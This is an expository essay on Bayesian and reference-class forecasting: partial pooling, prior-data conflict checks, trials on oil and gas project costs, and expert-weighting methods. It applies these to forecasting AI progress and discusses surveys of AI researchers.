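A forecaster may have several reference classes, all of doubtful relevance. For an AI developer's next model, the classes might be the developer's earlier models, large software projects at other companies, and supercomputer installations. Suppose the forecaster has records of four projects in each class, and the average schedule overruns are 10%, 30% and 50%, respectively.

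One option is to choose a class and ignore the others, which leaves four cases. Another is to merge all twelve, which treats a supercomputer as just another AI model. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the classes together, so that each borrows information from the others in proportion to how alike they appear. It pulls each class's average toward the overall average, and the weight that a class's own average keeps is:

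w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of projects within a class, n is the number of projects in the class, and τ is the standard deviation of the classes' true averages. If τ is zero, the classes all have the same true average and the forecaster should merge them. Data from one class are almost no help in estimating another's average when τ is very large.

Suppose projects within a class have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average of four projects then has a standard error of 15 points, so the three averages would differ somewhat even if the classes were identical. The observed averages have a standard deviation of 20 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance gives τ² = 400 − 225 = 175, so τ is about 13 points and w is 0.44. The estimate for the class with the 50% overrun falls to 39%, and the estimate for the class with the 10% overrun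 rises to 21%.

The estimate of 13 points rests on only three numbers, so an 80% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to 60 points. If τ is 0, the forecaster should merge the classes and use 30% for all of them. If it is 60, the forecast for the class with the 50% overrun should be 49%. The data hardly help to choose between these, although the method was meant to use the data to set how much each class borrows from the others.

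More projects in each class wouldn't help much. With a thousand projects in each and the same three averages, the interval would still run from 13 to 62 points, because there would still be only three classes. With twenty classes of four projects and the same spread between averages, it would run from 7 to 21 points. Adding a doubtful fourth class helps a little, but twenty classes are hard to find for frontier AI.

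Simple estimates of τ are also often exactly zero. If the true τ in this example were 13 points, the subtraction above would give zero or less 43% of the time. Software that then set τ to zero would merge three different classes and report far too much certainty.

Statisticians deal with this by putting a prior on τ. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that the inverse-gamma family, a popular and supposedly neutral choice, can cause serious problems. When there are few groups, he recommends the half-t family of heavy-tailed distributions cut off at zero. In a later post, Gelman (2011) describes a method he developed with colleagues that uses a weak prior to keep the estimate above zero. Both approaches stabilize the results, but the added stability comes from the prior, so the forecaster must still judge how different AI models are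 from supercomputers.

That judgment matters even more if the new project belongs to none of the three classes. The forecaster would then start from the overall average of 30% and allow for the spread between classes as well as within them. The forecast's standard deviation would be 31 points if τ is zero and 76 points if τ is 60.

### The reference class problem

Partial pooling also does not determine which classes to include. Adding a fourth class with an average overrun of 150% would raise the overall average in the example from 30% to 60%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, writes that it arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

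A forecaster who uses the narrowest reference class that fits soon runs out of data. Suppose that 60 of 100 first-of-a-kind projects finished late, and that one developer finished 2 of its 10 projects late. The developer now starts a first-of-a-kind project. If only two of its past projects were first-of-a-kind, both could have been late or both on time. The base rates of 60% and 20% are therefore compatible with any rate of lateness from 0% to 100% among the developer's first-of-a-kind projects, which is the class the forecaster wants. Narrowing the class until it includes everything distinctive about the new project leaves no past cases.

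Philosophers have mostly treated the reference class problem as an objection, often a fatal one, to frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations face it too, including the subjectivist one that Bayesian forecasting usually relies on. A Bayesian can hold any coherent prior without mentioning a reference class. But one who wants the prior to reflect past events must decide which ones count, and other reasonable people will choose differently. Forecasters who estimate the chance that a technology succeeds on its first trial face this choice before they have any data.

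One response is that each reference class gives a correct probability, conditional on belonging to that class. The chance of delay is 60% given that a project is new and 20% given that this developer is in charge. That removes the contradiction, but a manager who has to set a budget still needs one number for a new project led by this developer.

### What the remedies give up

Forecasters can't remove these problems, but they can reduce their effects. The main methods for doing so treat disagreement differently, and the two experts from earlier are a convenient case for testing them.

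**Model averaging** keeps every model and weights each by how well it predicted the data. Suppose a forecaster first trusts the two experts equally, then sees four independent readings that average seven years. The first expert now expects 4.5 years and the second 8.5. The readings were 2.7 times as probable under the second expert's prior, so that expert gets 73% of the weight, and the averaged forecast is 7.4 years.

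This uses all the information, but the weights depend on very little evidence. Even if the project finished after exactly seven years, the odds in favor of the second expert would be only 7.4 to 1, because one project tests each expert's prior only once. Reporting 7.4 years also hides that neither expert considers that the most likely duration.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that experts at a workshop increasingly expected the field to need several models rather than one. They cite weather forecasting, where averaging models has produced well-calibrated probabilities. But weather forecasters can check their models against the weather every day. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, so nobody can check the models against them. The weight given to each model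 in an average would therefore come mostly from judgment. So would the weights given to rival growth curves that fit past benchmark scores equally well but diverge afterwards.

The paper argues that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. This is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but models of AI risk or progress often rely on the same few benchmarks and experts. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence, because they may share the same errors, as repeated readings from a biased instrument do.

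**Robust Bayes** uses no weights. The forecaster updates every prior in a set and reports the range of answers. If the set contains every prior with a mean from 2 to 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, the four readings give a range from 4.5 to 8.5 years. A company deciding whether a three-year lease on a data center would outlast the project gets the same answer at both ends of the range. But if it is choosing between a five-year and an eight-year lease, its decision depends on which expert it believes.

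The range contains no probabilities, however, so the company can't use it to judge how likely 8.5 years is compared with 4.5. Somebody must also choose the set of priors. If it contains only moderate priors, the range will be reassuringly narrow, and if it allows any prior mean, no finite number of readings will narrow the range. Still, when there are only a few readings, a range is probably the most useful thing to report. Jackson and colleagues warn that with sparse data, small changes in assumptions can change a model's conclusions a lot, and a single averaged number doesn't show this.

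A range of estimates may be enough for some purposes and not others. Two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage from an AI system and still rank safety measures in the same order. Someone choosing between the measures could use that ranking, while a regulator setting a limit on acceptable risk would need a cautious upper estimate.

**Heavy-tailed priors** let an expert's estimate move further toward the data when the data are surprising. Suppose the first expert replaces the normal prior with a Student-t prior that has the same center and scale and three degrees of freedom. The expert's estimate barely changes if four readings average four years, rising from 3.0 years to 3.1, but it rises from 6.0 to 8.1 if they average ten.

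This is a sensible safeguard against overconfident experts, but it assumes that the surprise comes from an error in the prior. If the four readings share a large bias, the expert has replaced a good estimate with a bad one. The forecaster could instead give the errors in the readings heavy tails, so that a surprising reading would have little effect and the forecast would stay near the prior. The thickness of each tail is again a matter of judgment, since a few readings contain almost no information about rare errors.

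Before relying on the result, a forecaster can formally check whether the prior and the data are compatible. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The model of how the data arise may be wrong, so that the data are surprising whatever the true value is. Or the model may be sound but the prior favors values that fit the data badly, which is called prior-data conflict. They advise checking the model first, because more data can correct for a bad prior but not for a bad model.

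To check the prior, they ask how probable it was, before any data arrived, that the data would be at least this surprising. For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and n readings with standard deviation σ, this probability is:

P = 2 × [1 − Φ(|x̄ − μ₀| / √(σ₀² + σ²/n))]

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If a single reading is ten years, P for the first expert is 0.07, which most statisticians wouldn't treat as a clear conflict. If four readings average ten years, P falls to 0.005. But if the readings average six years, halfway between the experts, it would take 97 readings for either prior to fail at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the experts flatly disagree.

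Counts of successes work similarly. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior is worth 25 imagined trials with 5 successes, and there are 10 real trials. One success in the real trials gives a P of 0.74, which is no sign of conflict between the prior and the data. Nine successes give a P of 0.0001. Bayes' rule would still combine the prior's 20% and the data's 90% into an estimate of 40%, with no indication that the two were incompatible.

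With very few trials, though, the check can miss almost any problem. The same prior gives any one trial a 20% chance of success, so P can't fall below 0.2 after a single trial, and passing the check at that stage is uninformative.

The forecaster still has to decide what to do after a failed check. *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) embeds the prior in larger families of priors, which can help identify the kind of conflict. Evans and Moshonov accept that an expert may have good reasons to keep a prior after a conflict, but they think anyone who will use the results should know about the conflict. They also assume that the forecaster has already checked the model. With three progress reports, the forecaster usually can't tell whether the expert was wrong or the reports are biased.

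## Tests on completed engineering projects

Construction and oil companies keep regular records of cost and progress, and many of their projects finish within a few years. Researchers can therefore give a model the early records of a completed project and compare its forecast with what happened. In most published trials, forecasts that combined expert estimates, past cases and early progress did better than extrapolations from progress alone. But the trials are small, and in the best documented one, a single project probably accounts for most of the advantage in forecasting costs.

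### Earned value management

These trials usually test Bayesian updating against earned value management, a project-control method that compares the budgeted value of finished work with its actual cost and time. In one example, an offshore platform had a budget of $231 million and a planned duration of 30 months. By month 16, the team had spent $103.8 million on work budgeted at $97.5 million (the earned value), which was 6% more than planned. The standard forecast assumes that the remaining work will overrun at the same rate, which gives a final cost of $246 million. The schedule forecast uses the month in which the plan would have reached the current earned value. That was month 13.6, so the work had taken 18% longer than planned. At that pace the project would last just over 35 months.

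This forecast has no prior, so it gives the latest report full weight, however early it comes. Garzanti (2018), in *Probabilistic estimate at completion of a project*, points out that the forecast projects a brief dip in performance near the start onto almost the whole project. The reports also contain errors. A company knows how much it has spent, but somebody has to judge how much of the work is complete, and a project with many different activities has no single correct percentage.

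### Three oil and gas projects

The platform is Project A in *A Bayesian approach to improving estimate to complete* (2016), for which Caron, Ruggeri and Pierini worked with Italy's largest oil and gas company. Project B was an undersea development budgeted at $315 million, and Project C was an onshore one budgeted at $1.5 billion.

The researchers sorted the company's completed projects into offshore, subsea and onshore classes, then narrowed each class to between six and eight projects by comparing features such as size, technology, client, region and risk profile. They then took a recent project from each class and treated it as unfinished, using only the records available up to a chosen month.

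For the expert estimates, the researchers interviewed five project managers who had not worked directly on the three projects. People asked directly for a probability often give a biased answer, so the researchers divided the possible overruns into intervals and asked the managers how much more probable one interval was than another, a pair at a time. They converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 9 and used software to find inconsistent ones. They then combined the answers, giving more weight to managers with longer experience, and fitted a normal distribution to the result.

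They joined the two sources in a mixture prior, where ε is the weight on the experts:

prior = ε × (experts' distribution) + (1 − ε) × (distribution of past projects)

A mixture keeps both distributions, so it can have two peaks if the sources disagree strongly. The researchers set ε at 0.2 for Projects A and B and at 0.8 for Project C, which was three quarters complete. They reasoned that experts become more accurate as a project advances.

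For Project A, the past projects had an average cost overrun of 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The experts expected an overrun of 19%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a weight of 0.2 on the experts' estimate and 0.8 on the past average, the mean of the prior is about 32%.

The progress report showed an overrun of 6%. The researchers assumed that the difference between such a report and the final overrun had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. They updated each half of the mixture separately, using the precision weights of the normal model. The past-project estimate fell from 35% to 30%, and the experts' estimate fell from 19% to 17%.

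The weight on each half changes too, as in model averaging:

ε* = ε × D_E / [ε × D_E + (1 − ε) × D_S]

D_E and D_S are the probability densities of the actual report under the experts' forecast and under the forecast based on past projects. The experts had expected a smaller overrun, so their weight rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The posterior mean is 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 17%, or about 27%. The posterior standard deviation is 20 points, so an 80% interval runs from about 1% to 53%, which would be of limited help in setting a budget.

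The table shows the cost forecasts for all three projects. Negative numbers are underruns.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical progress | 36% | 15% | 76% |
| Average of past projects | 35% | 8% | 23% |
| Experts' average | 19% | −8% | 26% |
| Mean of the prior | 32% | 5% | 25% |
| Overrun reported so far | 6% | −60% | 2% |
| Assumed noise (points) | 45 | 55 | 35 |
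| Mean of the posterior | 27% | 2% | 19% |

Caron and colleagues then compared the forecasts with the final results. For cost, the mean squared error was 0.0123 for the Bayesian model and 0.1683 for earned value management. For time, it was 0.0093 and 0.0355. These correspond to typical errors of 11 and 41 percentage points for cost, and 10 and 19 for time. They describe the Bayesian model's squared error as ten times lower for both, but it was about fourteen times lower for cost and only about four times lower for time.

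### Where the advantage came from

Much of the advantage on cost probably came from Project B. By month 13, its team had spent $32.6 million on work budgeted at $80.6 million. Extrapolating that 60% underrun gives a final cost of $127 million for a project budgeted at $315 million, a forecast few managers would have believed.

Caron and colleagues don't report the final costs, or whether the errors average one forecast per project or several. If they used one forecast per project, Project B accounted for 70% of earned value management's total squared error if it finished on budget, and 90% if it finished 8% over budget, like the average project in its class. On the other two projects, the Bayesian model's squared error would be a quarter of earned value management's in the first case and two thirds in the second. An advantage of that size on two projects could easily be luck.

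The 60% figure also depends on how the company measured progress. Garzanti writes that earned value is usually calculated by multiplying the budget by the percentage of work completed. Caron and colleagues list physical progress of 14.5% for Project B, which by this calculation would give an earned value of $45.8 million and an underrun of 29%. For Project A, the same calculation would turn a 6% overrun into a 23% overrun. The company may have had good reasons to weight the work differently, but the choice changes the observation by more than the Bayesian update changed the forecast.

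Caron and colleagues did not score the prior alone, so their test can't show whether updating helped. For Project B, the prior was 5% and the posterior was 2%. The model beat earned value management on that project while giving the progress report almost no weight, and a forecaster who had never seen the report would have done about as well. To test whether early progress improves a forecast, a trial needs at least three forecasts for each project: one from the prior alone, one from progress alone and one from both.

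The priors were probably too narrow as well. The model treats the average and spread of each class as known, but six to eight projects can't establish either very precisely. The small-sample formula in the previous section gives an 80% interval about a fifth wider than the model's for classes of this size. Three outcomes are too few to show whether the model's intervals were calibrated.

### Noise that depends on disagreement

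The assumed noise of 45 points for Project A came from a table that Caron and colleagues drew up by judgment. The noise falls as the project advances and rises with the distance between the report and the mean of the prior. For cost, the values in percentage points are:

| Physical progress | Report within 5 points of the prior | 5 to 10 points away | More than 10 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 35 | 45 | 55 |
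| 30% to 65% | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Over 65% | 15 | 25 | 35 |

Reducing the noise over time is reasonable, because a report on 90% of the work already includes most of the final cost. *Forecasting Accuracy of In-Progress Activity Duration and Cost Estimates* (2020) provides some support. In its data on over 3,000 partly finished activities from real projects, the remaining variability fell linearly as activities approached completion.

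Making the noise depend on disagreement with the prior is harder to justify. Caron and colleagues argue that the prior combines two sources and is therefore a valid forecast, so a report far from it deserves less trust. But this assumes the prior is right, which is what the report is supposed to test. If the experts and the past projects are both misleading, the model will discount the reports that could correct them.

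The rule had a large effect on the forecast for Project A. The project's cost report was 26 points below the prior, so the model assigned it a noise of 45 points. The schedule report from the same month was close to the prior and was assigned a noise of 25 points. The forecast overrun fell from 32% to 27%. It would have fallen to about 20% if the cost report had also been assigned a noise of 25 points.

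With this table, a more surprising report can also move the forecast less. If Project A's cost report had been 10 points below the prior, its noise would have been 35 points and it would have lowered the forecast by about 3 points. A report 11 points below the prior would have had a noise of 45 points and lowered the forecast by only 2.3 points.

The rule can also hide a conflict between the prior and the data. At the table's lowest noise value for such an early report, the prior implied roughly a 9% chance of a report at least as surprising as the one received for Project B. The rule raises the noise to 55 points, which increases that chance to 26%, so the report no longer looks very unusual.

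Discounting the report on Project B was still sensible, and a model that always assumed noise of 35 points would have forecast an underrun of about 5%. Heavy-tailed noise, which allows for occasional wild errors in the reports, would be a more consistent way to get this protection. The forecaster would choose the shape of the noise before seeing how far the report was from the prior. A company with enough records could estimate the noise by comparing past projects' early reports with their final costs. *What CPI = 0.85 Really Means* takes a similar approach, studying how well the ratio of earned value to actual cost predicts the probability of an overrun.

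### What hindsight could do

For the replay, the researchers asked the five managers to base their estimates only on what was known at the chosen month. People find this hard if they have heard how a project ended. The managers had not worked directly on the three projects, but they could have heard about them.

Project C was 76% complete and only 2% over budget, yet its managers expected it to finish 26% over. The remaining work would have had to cost 85% more than planned for that to happen. Caron and colleagues explain that political disputes, bad weather or conflict can cause a drastic deterioration late in an oil and gas project. The past projects support the managers' forecast, since they had overrun by 23% on average. But managers who knew that Project C had ended badly would have given a similar forecast, and their opinion had 80% of the weight in the prior.

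Hindsight could also have affected the researchers, who chose the similarity criteria, the noise table and the values of ε. Even in good faith, they could have made choices that suited the three outcomes. Publishing the settings before the projects finished would have ruled this out. Giving the managers disguised versions of the projects would have reduced the risk that hindsight affected them.

The model also counted the progress data twice, once in the managers' estimates, which they gave after seeing the data, and again when it updated those estimates. The effect was probably small for Projects A and B, where the experts' estimates had little weight, but larger for Project C. A forecaster could avoid this double counting by interviewing experts before showing them any results, or by asking them only about the remaining work.

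### Other trials on real projects

Caron and colleagues were extending an earlier model that combined progress data with expert opinion, from *A Bayesian approach to improve estimate at completion in earned value management* (Caron, Ruggeri and Merli, 2013). Gardoni, Reinschmidt and Kumar (2007) had already used past projects in *A Probabilistic Framework for Bayesian Adaptive Forecasting of Project Progress*. They forecast a project's S-curve, the path of its cumulative progress, which typically rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the end. According to Caron and colleagues' summary of the results, the method was more accurate than earned value management, and data from similar projects were important for reliable predictions early on.

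*Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using bayesian inference and the beta distribution* (Kim and Reinschmidt, 2009) also fits an S-curve. Its prior comes from the original estimate of the project's duration, and the decision maker chooses how much confidence to place in that estimate. In their comparison, the method was much more accurate early in the project than earned value management. It was only as accurate as the critical path method, which calculates the finishing date from the longest chain of dependent tasks, but it needs data only on overall progress rather than on every task.

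The next year, in *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using Kalman filter*, Kim and Reinschmidt replaced the curve with a filter that tracks how far behind schedule the project is and how fast the delay is growing. They applied it to two real projects. Garzanti later adapted the filter to costs and tested it on three oil and gas projects. Throughout the initial phase, it had lower percentage errors than a version of earned value management that averages the last three periods. Kim's later cost model, in *Integrating risk assessment and actual performance for probabilistic project cost forecasting*, starts from the risk assessment a company makes before the project begins.

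Tunnels are unusually well suited to updating because the crew repeats much the same operations for a long time. *Bayesian Updating Application into Simulation in the North Edmonton Sanitary Trunk Tunnel* (2006) describes how researchers simulated the construction of a Canadian sewer tunnel and revised the simulation's inputs as digging progressed. They found that updating greatly improved the projections. Each stretch of tunnel provides evidence about the next, so a single project can supply many fairly comparable observations. Early progress is much less informative when later stages involve different work, such as drilling wells and laying a pipeline for an oil platform.

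The broadest evidence from real projects comes from a large database built by Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke. In *Empirical Evaluation of Earned Value Management Forecasting Accuracy for Time and Cost* (2015), they evaluated the standard earned value forecasts on 51 projects. Batselier's dissertation, *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control* (2016), reports that these forecasts could be highly accurate, so earned value management is a more serious rival than its failure on Project B suggests.

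Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) then tested the outside view by itself. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, they compared forecasts based on similar completed projects with the usual methods, including earned value management and simulation of the project plan. According to the dissertation, the forecasts from past projects were the most accurate for both cost and time. This supports the suspicion that much of Caron and colleagues' gain came from the prior.

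In *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017) gave a project's recent progress data more weight than its older data. A single parameter sets how quickly old data lose influence, much like the gain in a Kalman filter, and a manager can change it during the project. On 23 real projects, this method was considerably more accurate than the best methods from earlier research, especially when it also used a reference class of past projects.

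The method isn't fully Bayesian, since it produces a single estimate instead of a posterior distribution. The study is still probably better evidence for combining the two sources than the oil and gas trial, because it covers far more projects and doesn't depend on interviews conducted afterwards. But it doesn't test expert priors, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work for a forecaster with opinions but almost no past cases.

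### A test on simulated projects

Ead (2020) argues in *Using Monte Carlo Simulation to Evaluate Performance of Forecasting Models* that trials on a few real projects can't validate a forecasting method. A method that is more accurate than others on one set of projects may be less accurate on another, and complete records of planned and actual performance are scarce. Even large samples can be unrepresentative. For example, Ead describes a 1994 study of 121 construction projects that all came from the same company.

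Ead used a program to generate 50 artificial projects, each a network of 6 to 30 tasks with random links, durations and budgets. The program then simulated each project ten times. In every period, the project's performance was outstanding, on target, below target or poor, and the chance of moving between these states changed as the work advanced.

Ead used these 500 runs to compare Kim and Reinschmidt's Kalman filter with two simple schedule forecasts. One assumes that the remaining work will go as planned, so a project three weeks late stays three weeks late. The other assumes that the project will continue at its average pace so far. The table gives the average percentage error for the least complex networks.

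| Forecast | First fifth of the work | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest goes as planned | 9% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Same pace continues | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Kalman filter | 14% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The filter did worse than both simple methods for most of the project, although Kim and Reinschmidt had reported that it improved on this kind of forecast. In the most complex networks, it was slightly ahead in the first and last fifths of the work. Much as one would expect from Bayes' rule, the simple method that relied on the plan was better early on, and the one that relied on observed progress was better after about 30% of the work.

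Ead found a similar reversal for cost. In 2014, Narbaev and De Marco had tested a growth-curve method on eight completed projects, and it beat earned value management on all eight. In the simulation, however, earned value management was more accurate throughout.

Ead concludes that validation on actual projects is flawed, but a small sample can't fully explain this reversal. If the two methods were equally good and the projects were independent, the growth curve would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons. The eight projects may have been unrepresentative, or the developers may have adjusted their method to suit them. The simulated projects may also behave differently from real ones. Ead asked construction experts whether a sample of them looked reasonable, but this is a fairly weak check on whether delays develop realistically.

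The simulation also gave the filter little prior knowledge. It assigned every project the same range, from 20% shorter than planned to 40% longer, and used neither expert opinion about the particular project nor a reference class. Ead's printed formula may contain an error. It sets the variance to a tenth of the planned duration, but under the standard rule for such ranges, that figure is the standard deviation. For a project planned to last 50 weeks, the printed formula gives a variance of 5 instead of 25. If the program used that formula, the filter's noise settings were wrong.

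The simulation is therefore a reason for caution about one version of the Kalman method, but it doesn't settle whether informative priors help. In the sample of runs Ead lists, some projects finished early and others late, and none overran its planned duration by more than about a quarter. A forecaster who trusts the plan will do well under those conditions. In the oil and gas classes, average cost overruns ranged from 8% to 35%, so there was a bias that a prior based on past projects could correct.

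According to Ead, Kim also ran a simulation study in 2007, using about 6,000 artificial projects. It compared the Kalman filter, the S-curve method, earned value management and the critical path method on accuracy, timeliness and reliability, and none was best in every respect. This result supports a more cautious conclusion than the small trials on real projects did. Simulations can show when each method works, but data from real projects are needed to establish how often those conditions occur.

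### When managers react to the forecast

Companies forecast overruns partly so that managers can prevent them. This makes the forecasts hard to score, because managers may act on a good warning and prevent the overrun, which makes the forecast look wrong.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 projects a 70% chance of going over budget. If nobody acts on the forecasts, 70 go over budget and the forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. If managers heed the warnings and keep 35 of those 70 projects within budget, the score rises to 0.35. That is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, so the forecaster appears to have no skill even though the warnings helped.

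People's reactions to a forecast can also make it look more accurate than it was. A manager who expects a 27% overrun might ask for 27% more money and then spend it. A forecast of a long delay might lead suppliers to put other customers first, which would add to the delay.

Replaying completed projects ensures that the model under test couldn't have influenced the managers, since they never saw its forecasts. But they did see whatever forecasts their company was using at the time, and Ead cites Kim's argument that project data should be independent of the methods under test. If a company used earned value management and its managers corrected the problems it revealed, the replay would count those successes as errors, a penalty a new model wouldn't face.

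Ead's simulated projects avoid this, because nobody in them reads the forecasts. The simulation results therefore apply most directly to projects whose managers do little in response to bad news. It is unrealistic to assume so little response near the start of a project, when Caron and colleagues say corrective action is most effective.

Forecasters can also record what managers do and include it in the forecast. Martens and Vanhoucke (2020), in *Integrating Corrective Actions in Project Time Forecasting Using Exponential Smoothing*, followed eight projects as they happened. They identified six kinds of corrective action and added them to the forecasting model. The forecasts became more accurate, especially in the middle and late phases. Early forecasts may have gained less because most of the corrective actions were still to come. Early in a project, a forecaster could give one probability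 of finishing on time if the plan stays the same and another if the manager adds staff. Only the forecast for the course the manager takes can be scored, so testing both would require even more projects.

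## Studies of how well experts estimate and how they revise

In the oil and gas trial, the researchers gave more weight to managers with longer experience but didn't check whether those managers estimated any better. Researchers in other fields have tested experts' accuracy by asking them questions with known answers, and forecasts of AI progress have now been scored too. Both kinds of evidence help a forecaster judge how far to trust an expert's starting estimate. Other researchers have studied whether people revise their own forecasts by about the right amount.

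### Eliciting and pooling distributions

Few experts can draw a probability curve, so analysts ask for some points on it. In *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for obstetric fistula, each expert gave a median and two ranges, one with a 50% chance of containing the true value and one with a 90% chance. An expert on an AI project might give a median of 18 months and a 90% range of 10 to 40 months. The analyst then spreads the probability between those points.

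The simplest way to combine several experts' forecasts is to weight the experts equally and average their probabilities for each outcome. Averaging the endpoints of their ranges can give a very different answer. If one expert's 90% range is 2 to 4 years and another's is 10 to 14, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 6 to 9 years, which excludes everything either expert thought likely, whereas averaging the probabilities keeps both original ranges in the combined forecast.

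Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges a common and severe mistake. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Over 570 questions from many fields, the typical error from averaging medians was 46% larger than the error from an equally weighted pool and 65% larger than the error from a pool that gave better experts more weight. The latter pool had an advantage, however, because its weights were set on the same questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were and pooling their distributions.

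A more fully Bayesian approach treats each expert's estimate as an observation with its own error. In *Project Scheduling Disputes*, Neely (2017) does this for task durations on NASA projects. The analyst then needs some basis for estimating each expert's reliability.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, proposed measuring how well experts estimate. Before giving the estimates the analyst wants, experts answer calibration questions from their field, to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, respectively.

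Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the mismatch, where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true values in bin k and pₖ is the share expected:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst gets the expert's weight by multiplying this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

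Suppose two AI experts each answer ten questions. For the first, five true values fall between the 5% and 50% quantiles, four between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and one above the 95% quantile, so T is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. For the second, three fall in each of the same two intervals and four above the 95% quantile, as might happen to someone who underestimates AI progress, so T is 11.8 and the score is 0.008. If their ranges are equally informative, the first expert gets 83 times the weight of the second.

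In real panels, too, a few experts can receive most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions, and two of them received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents, who are still in training, so weighting by experience would have favored their colleagues. The pooled risks of death within 30 days ranged from 21% to 63% across the cases with equal weights, and from 12% to 51% with Cooke's weights. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of individual experts across 33 studies were statistically accurate.

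#### The dispute over validation

In early comparisons, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens examined, and in 32 of the 33 in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). But these comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to Cooke and Goossens's comparison, and adds that they measured success with the same formula that had produced the weights.

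In a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's questions, scored the pooled forecasts on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.6 times as high. The ratio was 2.0 in studies where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 in the others.

This addresses the reuse of questions but not the choice of measure, since the combined score still multiplies calibration by informativeness. Equal weights had slightly better calibration on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.50.) Performance weights had the higher combined score because they gave narrower ranges. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study,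 found the same trade-off, and performance weights had the higher combined score in only 62% of cases.

The calibration score also isn't a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives experts their best expected score when they state what they believe. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, with five above the expert's medians and five below, would score 0.55. The first expert in the example scored 0.68 with one true value outside the ranges, so an expert could raise their score by giving a deliberately bad range on one question.

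Some experts are clearly better than others, but ten questions may be too few to identify them. To test whether experts differ at all, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. They found that luck would produce differences as large as the real ones less than about one time in a million. Measuring how much individual experts differ requires far more data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) includes Bolger and Rowe's argument that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

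Weighting experts equally is probably the safer choice when forecasting frontier AI. The main proven benefit of Cooke's method is a narrower forecast, and forecasters who have few past cases are more likely to be overconfident than too vague. The calibration questions would also have to resemble the real one. An expert's accuracy in predicting next year's benchmark scores may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the same expert's forecast for 2040.

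### How wording moved AI researchers' answers

Katja Grace and colleagues run the largest surveys of AI researchers, polling thousands who have published at leading AI conferences and giving every respondent equal weight. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

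These dates are now mostly of historical interest, but they still show how wording affects estimates. The researchers asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in wording could shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. The median moved about as far in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

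The definitions mattered even more. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, yet the 2023 medians for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires deployment. But respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether companies would adopt it, so much of the gap probably reflects how people react to the words "task" and "occupation".

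A forecaster who takes a prior from such a survey should therefore widen it. Nearly 2,800 people answered in 2023, so the sampling error is small. But the question's wording affects everyone who reads it, so adding respondents doesn't reduce any error the wording causes.

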